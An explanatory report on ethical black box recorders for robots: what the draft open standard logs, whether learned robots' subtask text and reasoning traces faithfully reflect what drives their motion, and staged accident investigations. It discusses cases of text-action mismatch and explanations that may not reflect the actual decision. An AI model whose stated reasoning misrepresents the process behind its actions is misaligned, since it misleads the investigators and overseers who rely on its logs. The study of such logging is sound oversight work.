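# Recording a robot's subtask text and reasoning as an ethical black box for incident investigation

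## The ethical black box and the text a learned robot produces

An ethical black box (EBB) is a device or software module that securely records a robot's time-stamped sensor data, actuator data and decisions so that investigators can reconstruct an accident. Roboticist Alan Winfield and computer scientist Marina Jirotka proposed it in 2017, modelling it on the aircraft flight recorder. Some newer robots use software that generates a plain-language description of the next step before the arm moves. These descriptions take up almost no storage and anyone can read them, so they are an obvious thing to record in the box. Their value as evidence depends on whether the robot's motion follows them.

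A robot's actions do not always match the text it produces. *Do What You Say* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a simulation in which a robot arm had to put a can of alphabet soup and some butter into a basket. Its model generated a plan ending in the statement that it now needed to pick up the soup, but the arm grasped the cream cheese. If a real robot made the same mistake with two medicine bottles, an investigator would have a log whose last sentence named one bottle and joint data showing the gripper closing on the other. That sentence may help the investigator establish what happened, why, and who should answer for it, by showing that the software had the task right and the fault lay in the production of motion. But the sentence may also have played no part in producing the motion, in which case it could send the investigator to the wrong component.

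### Flight recorders and the 2017 proposal

Airliners carry a flight data recorder, which stores readings such as altitude, airspeed, heading and control positions, and a cockpit voice recorder, which stores the crew's speech and other cockpit sounds, including alarms. Investigators want both because the readings can show that a pilot pushed the nose down, while the conversation may reveal that the crew believed the aircraft was about to stall. Futurism's *Experts Want Robots to Have an “Ethical Black Box”*, a press account of the 2017 proposal, mentions both devices and credits aviation's safety record partly to its habit of investigating accidents.

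*The case for an ethical black box* (Winfield and Jirotka, 2017) proposed that robots and autonomous systems have a device, modelled on the data recorder, that continuously records sensor data and "relevant internal status data". In a blog post about the paper, also titled *The case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017), Winfield argued that every robot should have one as standard, because without it nobody can properly investigate a robot accident. When he began to program one, he described it in Robohub's *Back to Robot Coding part 2* (2021) as a conceptually very simple data logger. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (2022), which Winfield wrote with three co-authors, turned the idea into a draft open standard.

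The word "ethical" seems to refer to the box's purpose, since the box makes no moral judgements. Winfield and Jirotka list ethical governance, traceability and responsible robotics among their paper's keywords, and they treat the recorder as an essential part of establishing responsibility. They argue that investigators need the record to discover how and why a robot caused an accident, and that until they know this, nobody can fairly decide who is accountable, meaning which person or organisation, rather than the robot, must explain and answer for what the robot did. They also claim that robots are unlikely to win the public's trust without the transparency a recorder provides.

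These links are not equally strong. Knowing the cause is necessary for assigning responsibility, but it isn't enough. A log can show that a gripper closed on the wrong bottle at a given second and still leave open whether the manufacturer, the hospital that skipped an update or the nurse who gave the instruction should answer for it. The claim about trust is a prediction, and a well-kept record of failures could just as well lower public confidence. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (Charisi, Dennis and colleagues, 2017), a position paper Winfield co-wrote, is more careful. It calls for designers, users and regulators to have as much transparency as each group needs, with the aim of "the right amount of trust", which would presumably be very little for a bad robot.

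Gregory Falco, of Johns Hopkins University, and an international group of co-authors made a similar proposal in 2021 for autonomous systems ranging from self-driving cars to lawnmowers. According to Stanford HAI's article *Should Self-driving Cars and Care-bots all Come with Black Box Recorders?* (2021), the group combined risk assessment before deployment, an audit trail that includes a black box, and adherence to local and national regulations. They expected insurers, courts and customers to press for the recorder, and did not ask governments to make it compulsory. An insurer wants to know a risk before covering it, and a court needs data to decide who is liable. The group also wanted companies to publish black box data and post-accident interviews so that outside analysts could study them.

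All of this predates the robots that produce the text discussed here. *Vision-Language-Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (Sa, Park and colleagues, 2026) credits a 2023 system, RT-2, with first showing that developers could adapt a model trained on images and language to output robot actions. Text from such a model fits the phrase "internal status data" reasonably well. It also invites comparison with a cockpit voice recording, but that comparison needs caution because the pilot who speaks also moves the controls, while the robot component that generates the text may be only loosely connected to the one that drives the motors.

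### Where the text comes from

A vision-language-action (VLA) model is a neural network that maps camera images and a language instruction to robot motion. Sa and colleagues describe its three usual components. A visual encoder converts the camera image into units that a language model can process. A backbone, already trained on images and text from the internet, combines those units with the instruction and, often, the robot's joint positions. An action head then turns the backbone's internal values into motor commands.

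Most current models issue these commands in action chunks, short sequences that the network produces all at once. For a robot with two seven-jointed arms, each with a gripper, a typical chunk covers 50 time steps with 16 numbers each, or 800 numbers in total. The robot often carries out the whole chunk before the model processes another image. The model doesn't need to write any text to do this, so a plain VLA model leaves a log of images and numbers.

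A learned robot can produce text when its developers split the work between a planner and an executor. The planner takes a broad instruction, such as "clear the table", and writes subtask text, such as "pick up the mug". The executor takes each subtask as its instruction and produces the motion. Sa and colleagues give π0.5, a 2025 model from the company Physical Intelligence, as an example of this hierarchy, but Wu and colleagues class it among the models in which a single network does both jobs. The planner and executor are roles, and an investigator can't assume that each is a separate piece of software.

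A robot also produces text when a single model generates a reasoning trace, a longer passage about the scene and the next step, before it produces an action chunk. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (Trinh, Azam and colleagues, 2026) describes one such model, DeepThinkVLA, which has 2.9 billion parameters. Given an image and an instruction, it generates a few sentences that name the objects in view and the movement to perform. It then produces ten actions and starts again with a new image and a new trace. In one simulated episode, the trace described a stove on the table with a knob that needed turning, and ended with the instruction to turn it.

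The model that Wu and colleagues trained determines when to switch between text and motion, and it emits a different special marker before each. The text lists the whole plan, the steps already completed and the current step, and it continues to guide the robot's motion until the model writes again. The last sentence logged before an accident may therefore be considerably older than the motion that caused it. If a recorder stored the wording without the time, investigators could not tell how old the text was.

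A third, more recent source of text is the note of intent that Du, Kuang and colleagues (2026) required with each robot command in *AgentRoboCritic*. They had GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's general-purpose model, control robots by writing numerical commands, and their software rejected any command without a note. Their results also give a good reason to record such notes. When Astra judged from the task, the note and the camera images whether individual actions had succeeded, it agreed with human labels on about 79% of 400 actions. When the researchers withheld the note, agreement fell to about 25%, mostly because Astra then marked actions as impossible to verify. The note helps because the same movement can be an unfinished reach, a missed alignment or a failed grasp, depending on its purpose.

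### The direct path from camera to motion

Let o stand for the observation (the camera images, the joint positions and the operator's instruction), z for the text and a for the action chunk. A model that writes before it moves first draws its text from the observation, z ~ p(z | o). It then draws the motion from both:

a ~ p(a | o, z)

The observation affects the robot's action both directly and through the text. The text does not record the direct influence, so what recorded text can prove depends on that influence.

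At one extreme, p(a | o, z) equals p(a | o), and changing the text does not change how the robot moves. At the other, p(a | o, z) equals p(a | z), and an investigator who has read the text has read everything the motion depends on. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), who work on self-driving cars, start from the same formula. Their ideal is a chain of the second kind, in which each stage of the reasoning depends only on the stage before it.

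A robot arm guided by short sentences could hardly reach that ideal. "Pick up the mug" contains no coordinates, so the executor needs the camera image to find the handle, and the robot can't work without some direct path from image to executor. For an investigation, it matters how much information that path carries. The sentence remains a good guide to the choice of object if the path supplies only the mug's position, but the log may mislead, as in the example with the soup and the cream cheese, if the path can also change which object the gripper goes for.

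Because of the direct path from image to action, text and motion can agree even when the text did not guide the motion. An image with one mug in it can lead the model to write "mug" and, separately, lead the arm to the mug. Ordinary training does little to rule this out. Foutter and colleagues point out that developers mostly reward the final action and leave the intermediate text largely unconstrained. They compared two versions of Alpamayo, a driving model, on 200 scenes and found that further training had often improved the planned trajectory while the text stayed the same or got worse.

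The tilde in the formula means that the model draws an action from a range of possible ones, so the same image and sentence can lead to different motions. Wu and colleagues used this to draw ten candidate motions for each step of the plan, simulate their outcomes and execute one whose outcome fitted the text. A replay, in which an investigator runs the same model again on the recorded inputs, may therefore not reproduce the accident unless the log also records the random draw.

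In some designs, the robot does not use its text to choose actions. *TacitVLA* (2026) describes a model that learns to generate reasoning text during training, but the part that produces actions does not read that text when the robot is at work. On tasks that need memory, the model writes its entries while the robot is already moving. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) compares models that write first with a variant that predicts the action first and explains it afterwards. Logs from all these designs could contain the same sentence beside the same motion, but the relationship between the two would differ. An investigator would have to know the architecture before treating the text as a reason for the motion.

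### Grounding, match, dependence and faithfulness

People who ask whether a robot "means what it says" may be asking about any of four properties, each of which requires different evidence.

Grounding concerns whether the text is true of the scene and of the robot's own state. Du and colleagues found that Astra sometimes continued a lifting or carrying motion after the gripper had lost the object. A note saying that the robot was carrying the object to the shelf would then be false, even if the arm moved towards the shelf as described. Camera images and gripper readings from the same moment would be enough to show the error, if the recorder kept them.

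Text-action match concerns whether the motion does what the text describes. Foutter and colleagues edited a cyclist into recorded images of a road scene and gave them to several driving models. One model generated text about the need to slow down but planned a trajectory that sped up, though no car drove it. Such a mismatch differs from a failed attempt. If the text says to pick up the soup, an arm that reaches for the soup and drops it has still followed the text, but an arm that reaches for the cream cheese has not. Du and colleagues distinguish the two, and report that contradictions of the stated object, order or category made up only 0.2% of Astra's failed actions, as judged by Astra itself.

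A robot's actions causally depend on its text if changing only the text changes the distribution of actions, so that p(a | o, z) and p(a | o, z′) differ for the same o. Trinh and colleagues instructed DeepThinkVLA to turn on the stove, let it generate its trace, and replaced "stove" with "cream cheese box" in the trace before the model produced its actions. In the episode they illustrate, the robot lifted the box. A log of a single run cannot show this dependence, because testing it requires a second run with different text. Actions can also depend on the text without following it. *When Reasoning Helps Action* (2026) reports edits to the same model's text that changed the motion, but not in the direction the new text called for.

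Faithfulness, the most demanding of the four, requires that the text reflect the process that produced the action. Wu and colleagues, however, use "faithfulness" for what this report calls a match. Foutter and colleagues consider a match necessary but insufficient. They check five links, including those from the scene to its description and from the stated justification to the trajectory, but concede that a model could pass every check and still compute its action without using the text.

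Their example is a car that changes lanes around a fallen tree, with text explaining that the tree blocks the road and the next lane is clear. They argue that if the explanation is faithful, the car should drive straight on once the tree is gone. That test is useful but incomplete, because a car that reacted to the tree only through the direct path would also drive straight on. Telling the two cases apart requires keeping the tree in the picture and changing the text. A log of the original drive doesn't include the results of either test.

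## What the draft standard records and what a learned robot adds

In their 2022 draft open standard, Winfield, van Maris, Salvini and Jirotka proposed a list of fields for a robot to log for incident investigators. The standard covers social robots, which work close to people, and is free to implement. It has a field for the robot's decisions and the reasons for them, where subtask text fits well, but no dedicated field for most of what an investigator would need to test that text.

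### Three kinds of record

The draft divides the log into three kinds of record, each made up of short labelled fields. A Meta Data record identifies the robot. A Data Data record gives the number of records in the log, the storage location for the next one, and the dates and times of the oldest and newest. Robot Data records, which make up nearly all of the log, hold what the robot sensed, decided and did. When the storage is full, the recorder overwrites the oldest Robot Data records, so the log always covers the most recent period of operation. The more data the robot stores per hour, the shorter that period is.

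When Winfield described his first prototype on Robohub, he insisted that data flow only from the robot's controller to the recorder, and that the recorder never interfere with the robot. This seems right, since a recorder that could affect the motors might cause the accidents it should document. For his test robot, the small two-wheeled e-puck, he expected the recorder to request data and the robot to reply. That works for a wheel angle, but if a robot writes new text twice a second and the recorder requests data only every two seconds, three out of four texts never reach the log.

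Each Robot Data record must carry its size, the date and time on the recorder's clock, the time on the robot's own clock, and a checksum. The checksum is a short code that can detect accidental corruption but not a careful forgery. Everything else is optional, so a log containing only these fields would satisfy the draft. The optional fields include the demanded and actual position of each actuator, battery level, touch and infrared readings, sound clips, camera frames, text commands, text replies and decisions. The draft is also inconsistent about what is required, because its example of a Robot Data record omits the robot's clock time, which its list of fields marks as required.

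Winfield and his co-authors suggest recording intervals that suit slow robots. Their possible default is one record every 2 seconds for actuators and short-range sensors, and one camera frame every 10 seconds or less often. The recorder stores irregular events, such as a user's command to halt, when they happen. A learned robot arm that performs 20 actions a second would perform 40 between two actuator records. In that time a gripper could close on the wrong bottle, let go and move away, and the log would have no record of it. The manufacturer of such a robot would have to choose shorter intervals, which the draft standard allows.

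The group seems to have published only version 0.1. In Robohub's *A draft open standard for an Ethical Black Box* (2022), Winfield called it incomplete because it specified only the data and their format, and he promised further versions. The list *publications and useful links*, from the group's RoboTIPS project, runs to 2025 and includes no further versions. The University of Oxford page *the open standard on the ethical black box for robots* reports that the group presented the standard to British policy makers, and links to the 2022 text.

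The researchers haven't always used the format themselves. Winfield, Webb and colleagues (2024), in *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation*, cite the 2022 draft, but their recorder wrote 12 values once a second to an ordinary CSV file. They also recommended adding a "heartbeat" record to show only that the robot is powered up and working. Without it, an entry full of zeros could come from a dead robot or from a faulty recorder.

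### The field for decisions and reasons

The draft's decC field records the robot's internal decision about its next action as a four-character code, optionally followed by text giving the reason. The manufacturer defines the codes. Winfield sketched the idea in his 2021 prototype, where the entry 2, 40, "avoid obstacle right" would mean that the robot had decided to turn left 40 degrees because of an obstacle on its right.

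Subtask text belongs in this field. The draft has two other text fields, txtC for commands that a person types or speaks to the robot and txtR for the robot's replies. A subtask such as "Pick up the mug" is neither, because a planner writes it for an executor. A reasoning trace also fits in this field, because the string has no fixed length. The code is harder to fill in, since a learned model doesn't pick its next action from a numbered list. A manufacturer could instead use the code to label the kind of text, with 0001 for a subtask and 0002 for a reasoning trace.

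The text fits the format but differs as evidence from the reasons Winfield had in mind. On a hand-programmed robot, a programmer might write a rule that turns the robot left and stores "obstacle detected" when the infrared reading on the right is high. The same rule produces both the motion and the reason, so the reason is correct as long as the programmer labelled the rule correctly. A learned robot has no such rule connecting the text to the motion, yet the two kinds of reason look identical in the log. A revised standard could at least require the manufacturer to declare which kind its robot stores.

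The draft's example record shows how much easier the older kind is to check. The decision has the code 0020 and the reason "obstacle detected". Two of the record's eight infrared readings are 0.23 and 0.15, while the rest are 0.05, and the two wheel values have opposite signs, as they would in a turn. An investigator who knows where those sensors sit on the robot can confirm from this record alone that something was there and that the robot turned away from it.

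One of Winfield's reasons for wanting a standard was that a robot could use its log to answer a user who asks "Why did you just do that?" But *On Robots with Reasoning Capabilities and Human-like Appearance and Behaviour*, by Salvini, Pattinson and colleagues, including Winfield and Jirotka, argues that investigators should not necessarily take a robot's own account at face value, because an explanation composed afterwards may not be faithful to the actual decision. Answers that a robot gives after the event should therefore go in txtR, as replies. If a manufacturer put them in decC, an investigator could mistake them for plans that existed before the accident.

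### A sample entry for a learned robot

Suppose that a care robot has one seven-jointed arm and a gripper, and that a nurse has told it to fetch the paracetamol. It carries out 20 actions a second in chunks of ten, and it writes a new text before each chunk, which makes two texts a second. Its manufacturer has set the recorder to store a record for every text. One such record, with invented values, might look like this:

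| Field | Content | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| RD | | Robot Data record |
| recS | 014:00000nnn | 14 fields, then the number of characters |
| ebbD | 2026:10:07 | Date |
| ebbT | 14:03:07:500 | Time on the recorder's clock |
| botT | 14:03:07:480 | Time on the robot's clock |
| actV | 001:+0012.40 | Actual angle of joint 1 (six similar fields follow for joints 2 to 7) |
| actV | 008:+0031.00 | Actual gripper opening, in millimetres |
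| decC | 0001:pick up the paracetamol bottle | Subtask text |
| chkS | 8 hexadecimal characters | Checksum |

The nurse's command is in the txtC field of an earlier record. This record has no image because, at the default interval, the recorder stored a camera frame at 14:03:00 and will store the next at 14:03:10.

Suppose the gripper closes on a bottle of ibuprofen at 14:03:09. An investigator could establish from a series of such records that the software was producing the right drug name until the moment of the grasp, and the joint angles would show roughly where the gripper went. This evidence would make a misheard command unlikely, but it would not show whether the model confused the two bottles, produced a motion that did not follow its own text, or produced a correct motion that another part of the software then altered.

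### What the entry leaves out

The record doesn't identify the model. In Winfield's 2021 prototype, the first field gave the robot's type, version and serial number, which is enough for a machine whose program rarely changes. But a learned robot can receive new weights (the numbers that determine how its network behaves) overnight while its serial number stays the same. The problem is worse when the model runs on another company's servers, as GPT-6 Astra did in the experiments by Du and colleagues. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a recorder for AI agents, warns that the weights behind such services change without notice, so running the agent again is "a new experiment, not a reproduction". A recorder could easily store the software version and a digital fingerprint of the weights file at each start-up, but the fingerprint would be useful only if the manufacturer also kept the file.

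The nurse's command is only part of the prompt, which is the full input the model received. The robot's software may add standing instructions, a list of completed steps or notes from earlier in the day, and any of these could have introduced the error. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) treats a model's complete inputs as necessary for reconstructing an incident, and recommends logs from every model in a multi-model system. For a robot with a separate planner and executor, that means recording the inputs to both, because an investigator who has only the planner's text can't tell whether the executor received it unchanged.

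An investigator who wants to know whether the model could have distinguished the bottles also needs the images exactly as the network received them, from every camera it used. The draft stores frames as JPEG files, which discard some detail, and robot software often shrinks or crops a frame before the network processes it. A label that is legible in the stored frame may therefore have been blurred in the version that reached the model, or the other way around.

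The record also doesn't contain the sampling seed, the number from which the software generates its random draws. Without the seed, replays can still show how often the model makes the mistake, but they may not reproduce this particular one.

The actV fields show where the arm was at one instant, whereas the model had produced ten actions for the next half-second. The arm may not have carried them out as written. *Inspect Robots* (2026), which presents software for testing robots, describes a typical arrangement in which the model's actions pass through an action manager, where a guard may clip them to the robot's operating limits. An investigator therefore needs all ten actions as the model produced them, the commands after any clipping, and the positions the arm reached. If the model's actions lead to the paracetamol and the clipped commands lead to the ibuprofen, the fault lies in the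 guard rather than in the text or the network. The draft's optional field for demanded positions, actD, could hold the clipped commands, but the draft has no field for actions that the model produced and the robot never executed.

The record also lacks the time at which the text took effect. Its two clock readings show when the recorder and the robot handled the data, but not when the camera took the image behind the text, when the model finished the text, or when the first action that used it began. In the sample case, these three times might be 14:03:07.1, 14:03:07.4 and 14:03:07.6. If a person moved a bottle at 14:03:07.2, the text would be out of date before the arm started to follow it, and the entry would show nothing unusual. A simple remedy is to number each text and store that number with every action chunk the model produces while the text is in force.

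All this could go into the log under the existing rules, because the draft includes a field, sysX, whose contents the manufacturer defines. But each manufacturer would then choose its own labels and units, and investigators would need its help to read them. Salvini and colleagues point out that this help is a problem when the manufacturer is a party to the dispute. A common format is supposed to reduce that dependence, so these items should probably have their own fields.

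### The cost of storing the text and its images

The care robot writes 7,200 texts an hour, which total 2.9 MB assuming 400 bytes each (about 65 English words). Images are far larger, at 307,200 bytes per frame in the draft's timing example. The totals below use that frame size for a single camera.

| What the recorder stores | Calculation for one hour | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Every text | 7,200 × 400 bytes | 2.9 MB |
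| Every action, as eight 4-byte numbers | 72,000 × 32 bytes | 2.3 MB |
| One frame every 10 seconds | 360 × 307,200 bytes | about 110 MB |
| One frame for every text | 7,200 × 307,200 bytes | about 2.2 GB |

The image totals are rough. The figure of 307,200 happens to equal 640 × 480, or one byte per pixel of a small picture, and a JPEG with those dimensions would usually be smaller. But the draft stores images as hexadecimal characters, two for every byte, which doubles the space, and many robots have several cameras. Images still take up most of the storage. Storing every action the robot carries out takes less space than storing its text, so there is little reason to leave a two-second gap in the actuator data.

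A manufacturer that looks only at these totals might keep all the text and leave the camera at its default. Investigators would then have 20 texts for every image and no way to check most of them for grounding. For example, the robot's text at 14:03:07.5 might be "the paracetamol is on the left", while the frame from 14:03:00 shows it on the left and the frame from 14:03:10 shows it on the right. If someone swapped the bottles at 14:03:05, the model's perception was at fault because it missed the change. If the swap came at 14:03:09, the text was true when the model wrote it. The joint angles can't show when the swap happened, since they describe only the arm.

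Saving a frame with every text would settle the question, but the recorder would run out of space for images much sooner. With 16 GB for images, it can hold about six days of operation at the default interval, but only about seven hours with a frame for every text. If a hospital robot worked through the night and staff discovered a medication error the next morning, the recorder might already have overwritten the images.

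To match images to text with less storage, a recorder could save a frame only when the subtask changes. If that happens every ten seconds on average, the total is the same 110 MB as under the default, and every subtask has the image it came from. This works less well for reasoning traces, whose wording may change with every chunk. A recorder could also hold the last few minutes of images in full and save them permanently when it detects a collision or a person presses the stop button. That would preserve the evidence of a crash, but the images would not be saved if the robot delivered the wrong bottle and nobody pressed the button.

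### Guidance on logging an agent's reasoning

Guidance for AI agents (software that carries out tasks by calling other programs) comes closer to covering the text a learned robot produces. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a set of research priorities from an international AI safety meeting that May, has a companion report on managing the risks of agents. The report advises developers to log an agent's inputs, its calls to other programs and their parameters, its outputs, the outcomes and its reasoning traces. Under reasoning traces, it lists how the agent divided its goal, which plans it rejected, and how retrieved information influenced its decisions.

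The draft standard can accommodate the first of these, because subtask text records how the robot divided its goal. It has no field for rejected plans, though they could matter a great deal. Suppose the care robot chose among ten candidate motions, as the model in *Do What You Say* did. If all ten had led to the wrong bottle, the investigator would suspect the network that produced them. If nine had led to the right bottle, the fault would lie in the selection. The investigator couldn't distinguish these cases using a log that contains only the chosen motion.

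The advice to record influence is harder to follow. A developer can log that a patient's chart was in the prompt, and the model's output may give the chart as the reason for choosing the paracetamol. Only a second run without the chart could show whether the chart affected the choice. In practice, a field labelled "influence" would hold the model's own explanation, which could be wrong.

According to the same report, Google's approach for its own agents is to log intermediate reasoning steps "where feasible", which allows for models with no readable steps. The report also warns that attackers could target the logs, since they may contain sensitive inputs. Where several agents work together, it makes the operator of the coordinating software responsible for keeping their logs consistent. By analogy, a hospital that bought a robot's planner from one company and its arm from another would need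 to know which company, if either, had agreed to match the planner's text to the arm's motion.

The guidance also has gaps. It sets no sampling intervals or field formats for joint angles and camera frames, which is where the draft standard is strongest. If a robot's log satisfied only the guidance, investigators could have a full account of its reasoning but no reliable evidence of where its gripper was.

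### Models that reason without text

Some models leave no reasoning text to record. In *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action*, Wu, Matsushima and Ota (2026) describe a model that reasons in latent vectors, which are lists of numbers that the network passes to its action-producing part and never turns into words. They argue that language suits motor control badly because one sentence covers many action chunks, so it has only a weak and indirect bearing on the next chunk, and because words convey exact shapes and distances poorly.

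Developers may well move from text to latent reasoning. The latent model's average subtask success was 40.4% higher than π0.5's on one real robot and 26.3% higher on another. The tests were small, with ten attempts per task on the first robot, but if such gains hold up, manufacturers will have a commercial reason to drop the text that investigators would like to read.

A recorder could store the vectors instead. The model produces at most two per query and compresses each into a code of 128 numbers, so at four bytes per number a query would take up to about 1 KB. The first robot queried its model ten times a second and the second robot twice a second. An hour of codes would therefore take up to about 37 MB for the first and 7 MB for the second, which is more than the text but far less than the images. The log would also have to identify the decoder, the part of the network that turns the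 codes back into a form the action-producing part can use, because the codes are useless without it.

Interpreting the vectors is the difficult part. Wu, Matsushima and Ota plotted vectors from a robot that was waiting to sort green socks while a person threw various objects in front of it. The points stayed close together while irrelevant objects arrived, jumped when the green socks appeared, and then occupied separate regions during pickup and placement. In another test, someone threw the socks from the robot's left to its right mid-task, and the vectors moved from the pattern of earlier left-hand runs towards that of right-hand runs.

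An investigator might be able to use this by running the care robot's model many times on each bottle and checking whether the vectors from the accident resemble those from the paracetamol runs or the ibuprofen runs. But the few published plots are only illustrations and don't establish how often such a comparison would give the right answer. The researchers note that their way of organising the codes does not guarantee that the codes have a meaning. This model, too, has a direct path from camera to motion, so a vector's resemblance to those from the paracetamol runs would not prove that the vector guided the arm.

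Other robots record their intermediate steps in a more readable form. *Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Robots* (2026) describes a warehouse navigation system that logs the objects the robot detected, the changes in its estimate of the situation and the actions it considered. A tracing framework in *Open, Reproducible and Trustworthy Robot-Based Experiments with Virtual Labs* (2025) records which vision method produced each interpretation of a scene, alongside the sensor data and commands. An investigator would learn more from either log than from the draft standard's fields. Both logs depend on software with separate perception and planning parts that expose their results, and a single network that runs from camera to motor has no such parts. A developer could run a separate object detector on the recorded images, but what it detects may differ from what the network responded to.

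The most useful things to log for this kind of robot are probably the exact images, the full prompt, the model version, the seed, and both the commanded and the actual motion. An investigator can then rerun the same model on altered images, for instance with the ibuprofen removed, even if the model never produces text.

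## Staged robot accidents investigated with a recorder

The group behind the draft standard also tested whether investigators could use a robot's log. Its research project, RoboTIPS, ran mock investigations of three invented accidents between 2022 and 2024. The accidents involved a care robot, a toy robot dog and a powered exoskeleton. Volunteers played the victims, witnesses and investigators, and each time the investigators largely worked out what had gone wrong. The machines were far simpler than robots that write their own subtasks, so the exercises are better evidence of how people use a log than of whether they should believe a robot's text.

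### The investigation framework

*Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) adapts its investigation procedure from aviation, rail and healthcare. An investigation has to establish what happened, why it happened, and what changes would prevent it from happening again. The investigators first gather information, including witness statements, the recorder's data, physical evidence and details of the setting. They then analyse the facts, draw conclusions and, if necessary, propose remedies for others to put in place.

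The framework uses why-because analysis, a method that Peter Ladkin and others developed for complex systems of people and machines. The investigators list the relevant events along with "unevents", which are things that should have happened but didn't, such as an alarm that never sounded. They put the accident at the top of a graph and work down through its causes. They test each link by asking whether the effect would still have occurred without the supposed cause, and remove the link if it would. An engineer can often apply this test to a hand-programmed robot by reading the code, but to test whether text caused the motion of a robot controlled by a learned model, the investigators would have to rerun the model with different text.

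The framework's proposed team has five members, three of them independent: a lead investigator, an expert on human-robot interaction, and an expert on robot hardware and software. The other two are a senior manager from the place where the accident happened and a senior engineer from the manufacturer, so both work for organisations that may be at fault. Their involvement is easier to accept if the inquiry exists only to improve safety. In aviation, Winfield and colleagues explain, nobody may use the information from a major investigation to punish individuals or pursue legal claims. But the 2017 proposal justified the recorder partly as a way to establish responsibility. If the aviation rule covered a robot's log, a court deciding on compensation would need its own access to the data.

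It isn't clear who would appoint such a team. In 2020 social robots had no equivalent of Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch, and the group doubted that the regulators for care homes and workplaces had the expertise. Investigations also depend on accidents being reported. Winfield (2025), in *Paris conference on Safe and Ethical AI*, welcomed the conference's call for mandatory incident reporting, which he had lobbied for.

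### The worked example of Rose's fall

In the framework's fictional worked example, Rose, who lives in a retirement complex with an assistive robot, climbs on a chair to reach a high cupboard and falls. A neighbour finds her some time later. The robot should have detected the fall and raised the alarm, but it did neither. Rose can't remember where the robot was. The neighbour doesn't recall seeing it, but the paramedic says it was moving aimlessly between the living area and the kitchen. A cleaner says she wipes the whole robot with disinfectant every week.

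The recorder's data cover the previous 24 hours. The robot kept losing its connection to the hub that links it to the home's sensors, including around the time of the fall, and its camera and navigation sensors were producing errors. The log contains several spoken requests for help with the connection but no entry for the fall.

The log shows that the sensors were faulty, but only the cleaner's statement suggests why. The spoken requests are the closest thing in the example to a robot's recorded text, and the investigators can check them against the connection data. The robot logged no fall because it detected none. Similarly, a learned robot that fails to notice a person in its path will probably write nothing about that person.

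The investigators conclude that the robot did not cause the fall, but that every way it might have learned of the fall failed. The robot was too far away to hear Rose, disinfectant had almost certainly damaged its sensors, and the home's sensors couldn't reach it. Rose had forgotten to put on her alarm bracelet, which relied on the same hub anyway. The investigators recommend first a backup connection, such as a mobile phone link, and second that the robot report a lost connection to a maintenance engineer instead of to Rose. Because Winfield and his co-authors invented both the accident and the log, the example illustrates their method but can't show that a real log would be as informative.

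### Testimony about a robot

During the pandemic, the project used the same story to study witnesses. Webb, Dumitru and colleagues (2021), in *Role-Play as Responsible Robotics*, interviewed 22 people online, none with a degree in robotics or medicine. Each played Rose's neighbour. A researcher narrated the scene, showed drawings of it and asked what the participant would do. If a participant spoke to Rose's robot, it replied only that it could not connect to the internet and needed help. The researcher then removed the picture and, playing the manager the next day, asked what the neighbour had seen and what the robot had been saying or doing. The study mainly tested the interview method, which produced detailed accounts without any sign of distress.

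Webb and colleagues describe a recorder's data as another form of witness testimony. The comparison is useful, but the recorder's data and a human witness's account are not always independent. If a care robot announces that it is bringing the paracetamol, the nurse may repeat this to the investigators and the log may contain the same words. Their agreement would show that the robot made the announcement, but not which bottle it was carrying.

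### The care robot and the toy dog

*What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* (Winkle, Jirotka and colleagues, 2020) describes the plan for a physical version of Rose's accident. The witnesses would not know about the accident in advance. The investigators would have one day. The log would probably include video, voice recordings, data from the home's sensors and the robot's own estimate of the user's condition.

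The team ran a pilot in Bristol in April 2022. Five colleagues from the robotics laboratory played the victim, neighbour, paramedic, cleaner and manager, and only the victim knew the whole story. The robot was a Pepper, a commercial humanoid on wheels. Two colleagues from Oxford inspected the scene, interviewed all five players and studied the log. Winfield reported that the two investigators correctly deduced the robot's role, though the testimony was "not always reliable". He withheld their detailed findings so that the team could use the scenario again.

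The full version followed in July 2022, with five volunteers and two new investigators, one an expert in accident investigation and the other in robot safety. The investigators also identified the robot's role correctly, according to RoboTIPS (2025). The project promised a full report in a journal, but its list of *publications and useful links* has no title that clearly matches. Without that report, outsiders can't tell which log entries led the investigators to their answer, or whether they considered a wrong answer first.

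The second scenario, in June 2023, concerned a girl whose attachment to a robot dog became addictive and stressful, partly because a software virus had changed the dog's behaviour. For ethical and practical reasons the team staged only the investigation, so they presumably prepared the log for the exercise. The investigators used the log and witness statements to find the cause of the misbehaviour. Evidence of the girl's distress would have to come mainly from people who knew her, rather than from the log.

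*Robots. What could possibly go wrong?* (Winfield, 2019) describes a plan to use a driverless car in the third scenario. The team used an exoskeleton instead.

### The exoskeleton accident

Winfield and colleagues staged an accident with an exoskeleton at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory in February 2024 and published a full account of it. The exoskeleton, made by Tribonix, weighs 6.2 kg and has powered elbows that help the wearer lift up to 6 kg. Its sensors detect electrical activity in the arm muscles, and a decision signal for each arm activates that arm's elbow motor. The recorder was meant to log 12 values: four muscle readings, the two decision signals, and the position, torque and temperature of each elbow.

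The enactment had six roles. Paul wore the exoskeleton and lifted boxes onto warehouse shelves, while Mike scanned the labels and supervised him. The others were a second supervisor, a senior manager, a paramedic and an expert from the manufacturer. Under the project's method, only the victim receives a full briefing, and the other volunteers know their own parts and improvise their lines. Two investigators arrived after the enactment, knowing only the type of robot involved.

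In the scenario, Paul and Mike get into a scuffle, and Mike falls and hurts his back. Mike claims Paul used the exoskeleton's extra strength to push him on purpose. Paul denies it and accuses Mike of goading him and trying to throw him off balance. Mike goes home. Paul ignores advice to take a break and starts lifting again without waiting for a replacement supervisor. A box falls on his face, and the second supervisor finds him unconscious. The paramedic can't move Paul's injured arm because the exoskeleton is stiff. Paul later says the device stopped responding and kept him from shielding his face. The manager believes Paul was still agitated and may have made a wrong movement.

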